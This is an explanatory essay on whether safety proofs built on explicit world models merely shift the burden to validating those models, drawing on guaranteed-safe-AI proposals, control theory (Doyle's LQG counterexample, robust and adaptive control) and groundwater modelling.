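# Whether Explicit World Models Merely Relocate Reliability to Model Validation

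## What a guarantee drawn from an explicit model says, and the objection to it

A world model is a description of how the world responds to actions, used by people or programs to predict the results of those actions. Engineers use such models to prove, before a machine runs, that it will stay within safe limits. The proof covers the machine's behavior in the model, so its value depends on how well the model fits the machine's actual surroundings. So critics raise the relocation objection, which is that such proofs do not make a system more reliable and only move the burden from checking the system to checking the model. Defenders mostly grant that the burden moves, but they think the model is easier to check. The argument is old in engineering, and philosophers raised a version of it against proofs of computer programs in the 1980s. It has returned with proposals to prove that AI systems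 are safe.

### One cottage, three controllers

Suppose the owner of a holiday cottage wants a heating controller that keeps the pipes from freezing while nobody is there. The requirement that the indoor temperature never fall below 5 °C is a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.

An engineer could start from an equation in which the cottage loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, say 0.2 kilowatts for each degree, and the heater can supply up to 6 kilowatts. This is an explicit model because people or programs can inspect its assumptions. At full power, the heater can keep the cottage 30 degrees warmer than the air outside (6 ÷ 0.2), so it can meet the specification on any night no colder than −25 °C. If the engineer then proves that the controller always turns the heater up in time, the owner has a guarantee,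 meaning a proof (in other cases a probability bound) that a system meets its specification, given a model.

The engineer could instead train a neural network on last winter's thermometer readings and heater settings to predict the indoor temperature an hour ahead. The controller would run this predictor on several possible settings and pick the cheapest one that keeps the forecast above 5 °C. Such a network is a learned world model, a separate predictor of consequences whose assumptions nobody can read directly. A third design has no separate predictor. A network trained by trial and error turns thermometer readings straight into heater settings, and its responses are learned behaviour. Anything it has learned about walls and weather is somewhere in its weights.

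*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of their surroundings. It ranks approaches to world modeling on a scale by how much safety each would give if it worked. The scale does not measure how likely each is to work. At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited.

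### Checking within the model and checking the model

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification within the model. Validation means checking that the model is adequate to the world for the purpose at hand. People who build simulations use "verification" a little differently, to mean checking that the computer program solves the model's equations correctly. Neither kind of verification requires observing the world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the usual questions, "Are we solving the equations right?" for verification and "Are we solving the right equations?" for validation.

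A model can only be validated for a particular purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as a matter of degree and ties it to the model's intended uses. It also defines a domain of validation, the range of inputs over which the model's output compares well with benchmark data or theory. If the owner's records stop at −8 °C, the domain of validation stops there too. The arithmetic is still correct down to −25 °C, but on a night at −20 °C the owner is relying on an extrapolation.

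A model can have the wrong parameters or the wrong structure. If the true leak is 0.3 kilowatts per degree, full power lifts the cottage only 20 degrees above the outdoor air, and the pipes are at risk below −15 °C. This is a parameter error, and a better measurement fixes it. If the pipes run through an unheated loft, the error is structural. The equation has a single temperature for the whole building, so no value of the leak makes it right about the pipes. Even experts can make large structural errors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

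Telling the two errors apart from data is harder than it sounds. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, start from a formula for the gap between a physical system and its simulation:

gap = α(x) + β(x) × (θ − θ*)

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the outdoor temperature, θ for the value that the modeller puts in for an unknown parameter, and θ* for its true value. The second term is the parameter error, which vanishes when θ equals θ*, but the first term remains. (The formula is an approximation for small errors, and their method adds a remainder for larger ones.) Observations show only the sum, and for any value of the parameter one can construct a gap that makes the fit perfect, so the data alone do not reveal whether the parameter value or the model's structure is wrong. To separate the terms, the modeller must also assume an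 average for α over chosen ranges of conditions, set to zero if nothing better is known.

Calibration, the adjusting of parameters until a model fits observations, can therefore hide a structural error. The cottage equation has no term for wind, so if the engineer tunes the leak to a month of mixed weather, its value will be too high for calm nights and too low for gales, even though the average fit looks fine. Li and Xiong note from earlier work that estimates ignoring the structural gap are biased and overconfident. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that validation must use data held out from calibration. Even that may not be enough for the cottage, because the model would also pass on other nights from the same month, so the owner needs to test it with data from a gale.

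### What the objection claims

A guarantee drawn from an explicit model is a conditional claim that the specification holds if the model is adequate. Adequacy is a weaker condition than truth. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features at the required precision, so Newtonian mechanics is adequate for much of engineering but not for electron orbitals. A proof that assumes Newtonian physics can still be good evidence about a machine in a quantum world, a point raised in the online discussion *Why Theorems?*.

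The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected to such guarantees in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you've just moved it around a bit". People who make this objection may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest version of the objection is that guarantees are conditional, which hardly anyone disputes. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model", and the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends their proposal, concedes at once that a model is never a perfect representation of the world.

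The no-gain claim goes further. It holds that validating the model achieves no more than spending the same effort on examining the system directly. This may well be true of some systems and false of others. It looks false for the cottage, since the owner can measure the leak on any cool, steady night. Once the indoor temperature has settled, the leak is the heater's power divided by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The model also doesn't have to be exact. If the engineer knows only that the leak is at most 0.3 kilowatts per degree, a model that permits every value up to 0.3 will do. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the world can do, so anything safe in the model is also safe in the world. The resulting guarantee is weaker, holding down to −15 °C instead of −25 °C. An over-approximation can also be too broad to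 be useful. If the model allows for a window left wide open on any night of the year, no heater can be shown to be adequate.

People disagree about how far this carries over to complicated surroundings. In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a critic suggested that arbitrary chains of events can affect the few variables that matter for safety, which would make predicting them about as hard as predicting everything. A defender replied that this depends on the specification, since an engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate.

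The false-confidence claim is that guarantees make matters worse because people forget that they hold only if the model is accurate, and so skip tests, run the system in conditions nobody validated, or do without a run-time monitor. Such a monitor compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. One critic, commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But a guarantee that depends on the model's accuracy is a reason to monitor, because the monitor checks that accuracy. The critic's remark is stronger as a prediction about how people react to the word "guarantee". Evidence for or against that prediction would have to come from how engineers, managers and regulators behave, not from mathematics.

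### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord and colleagues put the conditional into numbers. They wrote about scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes, but their reasoning applies to any risk figure that someone derives from a model. Let X be the harmful event, and let A mean that the argument behind the figure is sound, which includes the adequacy of its model. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

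The total risk is the risk if the model is right times the probability that it is right, plus the risk if the model is wrong times the probability that it is wrong. A proof gives only the first of these four quantities, P(X | A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion if the model is good, and there is a 1% chance that the model is bad. The good-model case contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The bad-model case contributes 1% of the risk under a bad model, which nobody has calculated. If a bad model makes disaster nearly certain, the total is about 1%, ten million times the proved figure. If the risk under a bad model is one in a thousand, the total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the proved figure. Tightening the proof to one in a trillion would barely change either total, but halving the chance of a bad model would halve both.

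The 1% figure can be compared with an estimate, cited by Ord and colleagues, that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The estimate is only a loose guide to engineering models, which engineers review in their own ways, but it makes a one-in-a-billion chance that a model is flawed look absurdly low.

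They also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the adequacy of the background theory (T), the adequacy of the model that someone derives from it (M), and the correctness of the calculations (C). On the assumption that calculation errors are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A computer-checked proof pushes P(C) close to one. This is valuable. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because one program supplied imperial units where another expected metric. But the proof does not change the other two factors, so the remaining doubt is about the theory and the model.

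Their main example comes from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began work, an analysis put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The analysis did contain an error. It used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They estimated the risk at under one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The case supports one half of the argument, that expert safety proofs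 contain unnoticed flaws. It also shows that P(X | not A) can be very small, so a flaw in a safety proof does not prove there is danger.

In general, doubt about a model can lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative figure is higher. The correction therefore matters most for guarantees that state the lowest risks. Adding a small chance of error hardly changes a stated risk of 10%. In a talk, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the probability that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that at such values the chance that the estimate is wrong far exceeds the stated chance of disaster.

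None of this establishes the no-gain claim, which would require comparing the total risk with the model to the total risk without it. The formula gives only the first. It does show how to reduce that risk. Validation lowers the chance that the model is wrong, and so does adding a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. If two independent models each have a 1% chance of being bad, both are bad only once in 10,000 cases. A run-time monitor with a reliable fallback lowers the risk that remains when the model is wrong.

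### Errors that accumulate over time

In that calculation, the model is either right or wrong once and for all. When a system keeps operating, its model can be wrong at any step, and a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues covers this case. Suppose a system acts in n steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the specification holds in the model throughout. The probability that the model is right for one step is at least 1 − ε, for two steps at least (1 − ε)², and so on. One should then believe that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

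Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives a guaranteed probability of about 0.37, and an ε of 0.000001 gives about 0.999. An ε of 0.001 would look respectable in most validation studies, yet it leaves the guarantee below one half. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. With an ε of 0.000001, the same controller's guarantee falls to about 0.37 after a million steps, or about 28 hours.

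These are lower bounds, and often pessimistic ones, because a wrong prediction need not cause harm. They can also be too high, because the multiplication is valid only if ε holds at each step given that the model has been right so far. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, has at most an ε chance of error, we can guarantee no more than 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001. Structural errors are also not independent from step to step. The pipes are in the loft every night, and the equation may be harmless for months and then wrong on every cold night in January. The footnote's formula converts ε into a safety figure, but finding ε still requires validating the model.

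### Testing behaviour instead

The rival method is to observe the system's behavior without using a model. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the system completes N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives roughly 3/N. After N trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For example, a million miles of driving without a failure rules out, at that confidence level, rates above about three per million miles.

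How practical this is depends almost entirely on how long a trial takes. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that a program running alone can complete about a million test cases per second on one processor core. For the cottage, each trial takes one winter night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | At one trial a night | At a million trials a second |
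|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 8 years | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 8,200 years | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 8 million years | 50 minutes |

For real-time software, the same work gives an example that needs 4.61 million hours of testing, which is over 500 years on a single machine. Testers can run many machines at once, but only if they are copies of the system that people will use.

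The bound also depends on use resembling the test. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, this requires at least that the test cases follow the same distribution as the inputs in operation and that the test hardware faithfully reproduces the real hardware. The 3/N rule gives no assurance about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those used to train or test the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two ways such inputs can arise. Human drivers may begin to drive more aggressively around automated cars as they get used to them, making the safe miles of earlier years weaker evidence of safety. Users may also look for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but people found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

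Testing also shifts the burden, to the assumption that future conditions will resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but a written assumption can be just as false as an unwritten one, and writing it down helps only if somebody can then check it, which will itself require empirical work. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) maintains that only testing validates our understanding of the real world, and in this respect the two methods have more in common than their supporters sometimes suggest. Someone who relies on behaviour alone tests the whole system many times in conditions like those of use, while someone who relies on a model tests its assumptions and trusts the proof to extend the result to situations that have not yet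 occurred.

How far the objection applies to a particular system therefore depends largely on four factual questions. Which assumptions, if false, could let the system violate its specification even though the proof is sound? Can anyone test those assumptions separately from the whole system, as the owner can measure the leak without waiting for a night at −20 °C? If one of them fails in operation, can the failure be detected in time for a fallback to work? How many trials, over how many years and at what risk to the people nearby, would it take to reach the same assurance by testing behaviour?

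## Optimal control: a stability proof undone by a small gain error

Control engineers encountered the relocation objection in the 1970s, with a design method whose controllers came with a proof of stability. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes a study in which such a controller unexpectedly brought a Trident submarine to the surface in simulations of moderately rough seas. Results for the F-8C Crusader aircraft were also disappointing. The proofs were sound, but they applied to a simplified model of each vehicle, and the theory at the time had no measure of how much a vehicle could differ from its model before the controller failed.

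### An optimal controller and its guarantee

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and adjusts its commands accordingly, as a thermostat does. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, and its gain is the size of its response to a command. If the true gain is 10% above the modelled one, every command has 10% more effect than the designer expected. A controller stabilizes the plant if disturbances die away instead of growing. Feedback makes up for some modelling error, and *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) gives uncertainty about the model as a principal reason for using feedback. A controller's margin is the amount of error it can absorb before the system becomes unstable.

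The submarine study used linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. This method starts from a linear model, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, and assumes that random disturbances and sensor noise follow bell curves. The designer penalizes the squares of the plant's deviations and of the control effort, and the method finds the controller with the lowest average penalty. The controller's Kalman filter estimates the plant's state (all the variables that determine what it does next) by running the model alongside the plant and correcting the estimate with each measurement. Its regulator then computes the command from that estimate as if it were exact.

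MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *LQG Robustness* (2008) explain that LQG is attractive because it always yields a stable system, so a computer can do the whole design and the engineer can concentrate on performance. But the guarantee holds only for the modelled plant.

### Doyle's counterexample

The regulator has wide stability margins when sensors measure every state variable exactly. According to Safonov and Fan, a 1975 master's thesis proved that the system then stays stable even if the gain falls by half or rises without limit in all control channels at once. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

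The example is small enough to check by hand. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m × u + w

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance, and m is the gain, which the model sets to 1. The only sensor measures x₁, with some noise. Engineers write the plant as m/(s − 1)², where s stands for taking the rate of change. The plant is unstable because without control each variable grows in proportion to itself.

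The designer chooses two weights. One, q, is the cost of deviations relative to control effort, and the other, σ, is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal regulator then multiplies the estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter multiplies its corrections by d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Whether plant and controller together are stable depends on a polynomial, which the blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out in full:

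s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 − (m − 1)df]

The system is stable exactly when every root of this polynomial has a negative real part. If the model is right and m = 1, the polynomial factors into (s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1). Both f and d are always above 4, so both quadratics have only positive coefficients, which ensures that their roots have negative real parts. The stability guarantee therefore holds whatever weights the designer picks.

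If m differs from 1, only the last two terms change. Stability requires both of them to be positive, which gives

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q = σ = 60, then f and d are both 2 + √64 = 10, df is 100, and m must stay below 1.01. A 1% rise in the gain is enough to make a provably stable system unstable. Smaller weights help only a little, because df approaches 16 as q and σ approach zero, so no choice of weights allows a rise of more than 1/16, or 6.25%. Larger weights reduce the allowable rise, although, as Doyle noted, engineers' folklore recommended them to make a design less sensitive. With f and d at 10,000, a rise of one part in a million destabilizes the system.

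These two conditions are necessary for stability but not sufficient. The complete test, the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, also compares products of the coefficients, which raises the lower limit on the gain. For q = σ = 1, the two conditions alone allow gains from about 0.88 to 1.06, but the system is stable only from 0.92 to 1.06. For q = σ = 60, the stable range is 0.93 to 1.01.

The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show the same problem in a more physical system, a cart that balances a pole. Their LQG controller is stable at the modelled gain but unstable when the gain is very slightly higher or lower. The notes call this an extreme case and add that lack of robustness isn't always a problem, but that the designer must always check for it.

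### The same plant with other controllers

Other controllers keep Doyle's plant stable over a far wider range of true gains. The table gives the range for each one, with q = 1 for all the designs that use a cost.

| Controller | Stable range of the true gain m |
|---|---|
| LQG with Doyle's noise, which enters both variables (σ = 1) | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| LQG with noise entering only where the command does (σ = 1) | 0.91 to 1.08 |
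| The same, with very strong noise (σ = 1,000,000) | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| Regulator with both variables measured | above 0.47 |
| Simple PID controller | above 0.33 |

The second and third rows change only what the designer assumes about noise. Moving the assumed noise hardly helps by itself. If the designer also pretends the noise is enormous, the filter relies less on the model and more on the sensor, and most of the regulator's margin returns. In Doyle's original arrangement, assuming stronger noise shrinks the upper margin.

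A PID controller, which is widely used in industry, computes its command from the measured deviation, its running total and its rate of change. The one in the table has no filter that runs a model, but its settings come from a cruder model, 1/s², which leaves out the plant's instability. It is not better in every respect, since a delay of about 0.08 seconds in the loop would destabilize it, while the LQG controller in the first row tolerates about 0.13 seconds.

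The mistake was trusting one exact model, rather than using a model at all. The stability guarantee assumed that the gain was within about a percent of 1, and nothing in the optimal design showed how sensitive the guarantee was to that assumption.

For a single plant, it would probably have been easier to switch the controller on and watch. With q = σ = 60 and a true gain of 1.02, a small deviation doubles about every 16 seconds, so a test of a few minutes would expose the failure. But such a test covers only the gain the plant has that day. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of an aircraft's control surfaces changes with altitude and speed. A test at one altitude and speed therefore doesn't cover the others, and a proof can cover them all only if it allows for a range of gains.

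### Proving stability for a whole family of plants

Robust control, the field's answer, provides proofs of that kind. The designer states a bound on the model's error and proves that the controller stabilizes every plant within the bound. If the real plant is one of them, this set of plants is a sound over-approximation of it. Plans for proving AI systems safe also use sound over-approximations.

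MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture, writes the true plant as (1 + δ) times the model. The relative error δ can differ between slow and fast signals, and it can be a complex number, so that it covers errors of timing as well as of size. Suppose δ is never larger than r. The error then acts like an extra push on the plant's input, at most r times as large as the command. The controller responds to this push with a further command, at most T times as large as the push, where T is the peak of its response over all frequencies. An effect that goes once around this loop comes back smaller if

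r × T < 1.

Engineers call this the small-gain condition. When it holds, a controller that stabilizes the model also stabilizes every plant in the family, provided that the error doesn't add or remove any unstable modes of the plant.

In Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60, the controller responds to a steady push on the input with a command df = 100 times as large, and its response is no stronger at any other frequency. The condition therefore allows errors below 1/100. The factor of 100 also explains where the 1% came from. At m = 1.01, the surplus gain pushes the plant with 1% of the command, and the controller responds with a command 100 times as large as that push, so the command sustains itself. If sensors measure both variables and q is still 60, the peak response is only f/(f − 2) = 1.25, and the condition allows errors of up to 80%.

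The condition can be stricter than necessary. It also limits a fall in the gain to 1%, though the system would stay stable under the LQG controller with a fall of nearly 7%. But the condition covers every kind of error within the bound, including small delays and dynamics the model leaves out.

### The burden moves to the error bound

A robust proof still assumes that the error is below r. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) write that the theory yields theoretically robust controllers but does not establish whether the physical system is stable. They also knew of no systematic way to choose the bound.

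Smith and Doyle proposed a test of whether any error and any noise within the stated bounds could have produced the measurements. They wrote that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Suppose an engineer claims that a device reproduces its input to within 10%, plus sensor noise of at most 0.05. An input of 1 should then give a reading between 0.85 and 1.15, so a reading of 1.2 refutes the claim. A reading of 1.12 is compatible with the claim, but it could come from a device error of 10% and noise of 0.02, or from an error of 7% and noise of 0.05. The reading is not enough to determine how much of the discrepancy comes from each source, and the next experiment may still refute the claim.

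This is true of any general claim about the world, so it can't count against robust control specifically. In practice, the width of the bound that the proof allows is what matters. It is hard to show that a gain is within 1% of its nominal value and will stay there as parts wear, but a rough measurement is enough to show that it is within 80%. The burden does move from the controller to the bound, but a good design makes the bound much easier to verify, whereas Doyle's optimal design made this about as hard as it could be.

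The bound must also cover errors that affect several control loops at once. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote American military specifications for flight control, which required margins to allow for modelling errors, ageing and faulty maintenance, but had engineers vary one loop at a time while holding the others at their nominal values. Real changes in air pressure affect all the loops together. The researchers construct a two-loop system whose margins look enormous by the traditional test, yet a slight unmodelled coupling between the loops can make it unstable. An engineer who bounded each loop's error separately could get both bounds right and still miss this instability. The researchers also complain that because "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory", models rarely come with a statement of the inputs for which they are accurate.

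Engineers can check a bound while the system is running even if nobody can prove it in advance. Smith and Doyle suggest using their test as a continuous monitor. A slow rise in the error needed to explain the measurements would point to wear, and a sudden jump would point to a failure.

### Letting the controller adapt

Another way to deal with an uncertain gain is to use an adaptive controller, which changes its own settings during operation according to the difference between the plant's output and the desired output. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable for plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, a structural property that determines how far its response lags behind very fast commands.

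Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that nobody knows this about a real plant, because every physical system has fast dynamics that no model includes. They simulated a simple first-order system with fast, heavily damped dynamics added. The adaptive controller became unstable when the commanded output contained a wave at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. In another run, the command was constant and a small, slower wave disturbed the output. The output seemed to settle while one of the controller's settings drifted, until the system became unstable.

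The drift occurs because the adaptation rule changes a setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. When a persistent disturbance puts the same sine wave into both, their product has a nonzero average, since the square of a sine wave averages one half. The setting therefore keeps moving for as long as the disturbance lasts. A weaker disturbance only slows the drift. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms only where a backup controller known to be stable, or some other safeguard, is available.

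Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, disputed the diagnosis in a commentary printed after the paper. He argued that a constant command carries enough information to determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a line of equally good combinations. A sufficiently strong, slowly varying command would determine both. If the command can't be chosen freely, the controller can monitor how informative its data are and stop adapting when they are poor. Rohrs and colleagues had already conceded part of this, but warned that even with informative commands the controller might tolerate only very small modelling errors.

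On both accounts, the stability proofs are valid but unsafe to rely on without a further condition, either on the plant's fast dynamics or on the commands it receives. A later paper, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, closes part of this gap by keeping the adapting settings within fixed limits, for linear plants whose state variables can all be measured. The ordinary regulator had good margins under the same condition.

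### Learning a model or learning a controller

If the plant's parameters are unknown, an engineer can fit a model to data and derive a controller from that model, or use the data to improve the controller directly. Linear control is one of the few settings in which theorists can compare the two approaches exactly, and the comparison bears on the no-gain claim that effort put into a model brings no extra benefit.

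*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) begins with the problem of checking a fixed controller by estimating, from a record of the plant running under it, how the long-run cost depends on the starting state. The model-based method fits the plant's equations to the record and calculates the cost from them. The model-free method is least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard technique that estimates the cost function directly from the observed costs. With enough data, the model-based estimate is always more accurate. In one family of plants with n state variables, the model-free method needs on the order of n times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

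They then compared ways of finding a good controller. The model-based method runs N trials with random commands, fits the equations and computes the best controller for the fitted plant. The model-free method, policy gradient, adds random variations to the controller's commands and shifts the controller toward those that lowered the cost. For a simple family of plants with n state variables, d inputs and trials of H steps, the excess cost over the best possible controller grows as follows, ignoring constant factors.

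| Method | Excess cost after N trials |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N |
| Policy gradient, plain | at least H²dn³/N |
| Policy gradient, given the exact expected cost from each state | at least Hdn²/N |
| Policy gradient, given the exact relative cost of each action | at least d²n/N |

With ten state variables, two inputs and trials of 20 steps, plain policy gradient would need roughly 40,000 times as many trials as the fitted model, and the best version would need about twice as many as the fitted model. The two improved versions use quantities that an engineer would normally need the plant's equations to compute. Tu and Recht also proved that, within this family, no method of adjusting such controllers can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor.

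This contradicts the no-gain claim, but under favourable assumptions. The comparison of controllers assumes a plant that is stable without control, no penalty on control inputs, inputs that can cancel the state completely, and trials of fixed length, so long-run stability is not at issue. All the results describe the limit of very large amounts of data. Most importantly, the true plant is linear, like the fitted model, so the model can have parameter errors but no structural ones. It therefore lacks the long-run bias of a wrong model, which is practitioners' usual reason for preferring model-free methods.

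*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes controllers designed by fitting a model and then treating it as exact, as in LQG. If the error in the fitted parameters is at most ε, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². For an earlier robust controller, which explicitly allows for the error, the known bound is proportional to ε. Since ε is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data lowers the first bound a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

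The result also covers LQG, the approach that Doyle had attacked, but it holds only if ε is small enough, and how small depends on the plant and the weights. For Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60, a 1% error in the gain is too much, because it makes the system unstable, so its cost is not finite. Mania and colleagues state that their controller's guarantee requires a much smaller ε than the robust controller's does. They also assume a linear plant, known cost weights and Gaussian noise. A designer with plenty of data can therefore treat the model as exact, but one with a rough model should accept some loss of performance in exchange for robustness. Neither theorem covers nonlinear plants, and in more general planning problems small model errors can grow with each step.

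Model-free methods have improved since. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, describe how successive proofs reduced the number of steps on the plant that policy gradient needs to come within ε of the lowest cost (ε now being a gap in cost) from about 1/ε⁵ to about 1/ε. Their own method achieves the 1/ε rate with high probability, using only a few steps for each improvement. Fitting a model in noisy problems has the same dependence on ε. In the noiseless problem that they mainly study, though, a fixed number of well-chosen steps identifies the plant's equations exactly, however small ε is. Fitting a model can also take less computation. In *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (2025), the model-based method took about 35 multiplications per time step for the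 smallest possible plant, against 86 for a model-free method.

Li and Xie say the main technical difficulty is keeping the plant stable during learning. Once a trial controller makes the plant unstable, its cost is infinite, and the data can no longer be used to find a change that would improve it. Their proof therefore assumes that the first controller already stabilizes the plant. For a plant like Doyle's, which is unstable without control, somebody has to supply that controller, and the obvious way to get one is from a rough model.

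## Groundwater models: whether a model of an open natural system can be validated

Engineers can usually test a controller on the real machine, but people who model groundwater can rarely run a comparable test. They know an aquifer, a layer of rock or sediment that stores and carries water, from a limited number of boreholes, and the aquifer may take decades or centuries to respond to a change. In the early 1990s several earth scientists concluded that nobody can validate such a model. If they were right, a proof about an open natural system shifts the burden of establishing reliability to model validation, which nobody can complete.

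### What the models compute and who relies on them

A groundwater model combines conservation of water with Darcy's law. Conservation means that whatever flows into a block of ground and doesn't flow out adds to the amount stored there. Under Darcy's law, water flows in proportion to the slope of the water level. The modeller divides the ground into blocks and specifies how easily water passes through each one, how much rain seeps in (the recharge), how much water wells pump out, and where rivers or solid rock form the edges. A computer then calculates the water level in every block, how fast the water moves, and how long a contaminant would take to reach a well or a river. Nobody can measure most of the inputs everywhere, so modellers calibrate them until the computed water levels match those measured in wells.

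Officials use the results of groundwater models to decide who may pump and where waste may go. In the late 1980s, Washoe County in Nevada agreed to a plan to export groundwater from Honey Lake Valley to the growing Reno area. *The Application of Ground-Water Flow Models as Predictive Tools* (Slosson and Mayo, 1992) reviews two models of the valley, one from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and one from the project's backers. Nevada's State Engineer received both as evidence of what the pumping would do.

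Planning for nuclear waste requires more of a model. *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (Nordstrom, 2012) describes how scientists had to plan a repository that would keep harmful radioactive material from reaching people or the environment for at least 10,000 years, while assuming that it would start leaking before then. The safety case for such a repository depends on its model in the same way a theorem does, though it isn't a theorem itself.

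### The argument of 1994

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the best-known case against validation in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They use "verify" to mean "show to be true", and accept that the mathematics inside a model can be verified. But they deny that anyone can show that a model of a particular site represents what actually happens there, which official definitions of validation required.

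Their first premise is that natural systems are open, meaning that things outside the description can affect the outcome. For example, an author sincerely promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains, but when it rains she goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was incomplete, and so are groundwater models. Modellers have measurements from only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. Drilling everywhere would not solve this, because closely spaced boreholes can change the flow they are supposed to measure. In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes adds that modellers may omit a factor because nobody yet suspects that it matters.

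The second premise is that different models fit the same data. When a prediction fails, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often not what, and a successful prediction may be the result of two errors cancelling out. In *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty*, Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues combined five estimates of recharge at Yucca Flat, Nevada, with five interpretations of its geology. All 25 resulting models were plausible given the available data.

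The third premise is that a logically valid inference can't run from a successful prediction to a correct model. If a correct model would predict certain water levels, and the wells show those levels, the model could still be wrong. Concluding that it is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, if an author stays home to work on her paper whenever it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may also stay home on dry days.

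Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and more strongly if they are numerous and varied, but can never verify or validate it. They think models are most useful for guiding further study, for example by showing what to measure next.

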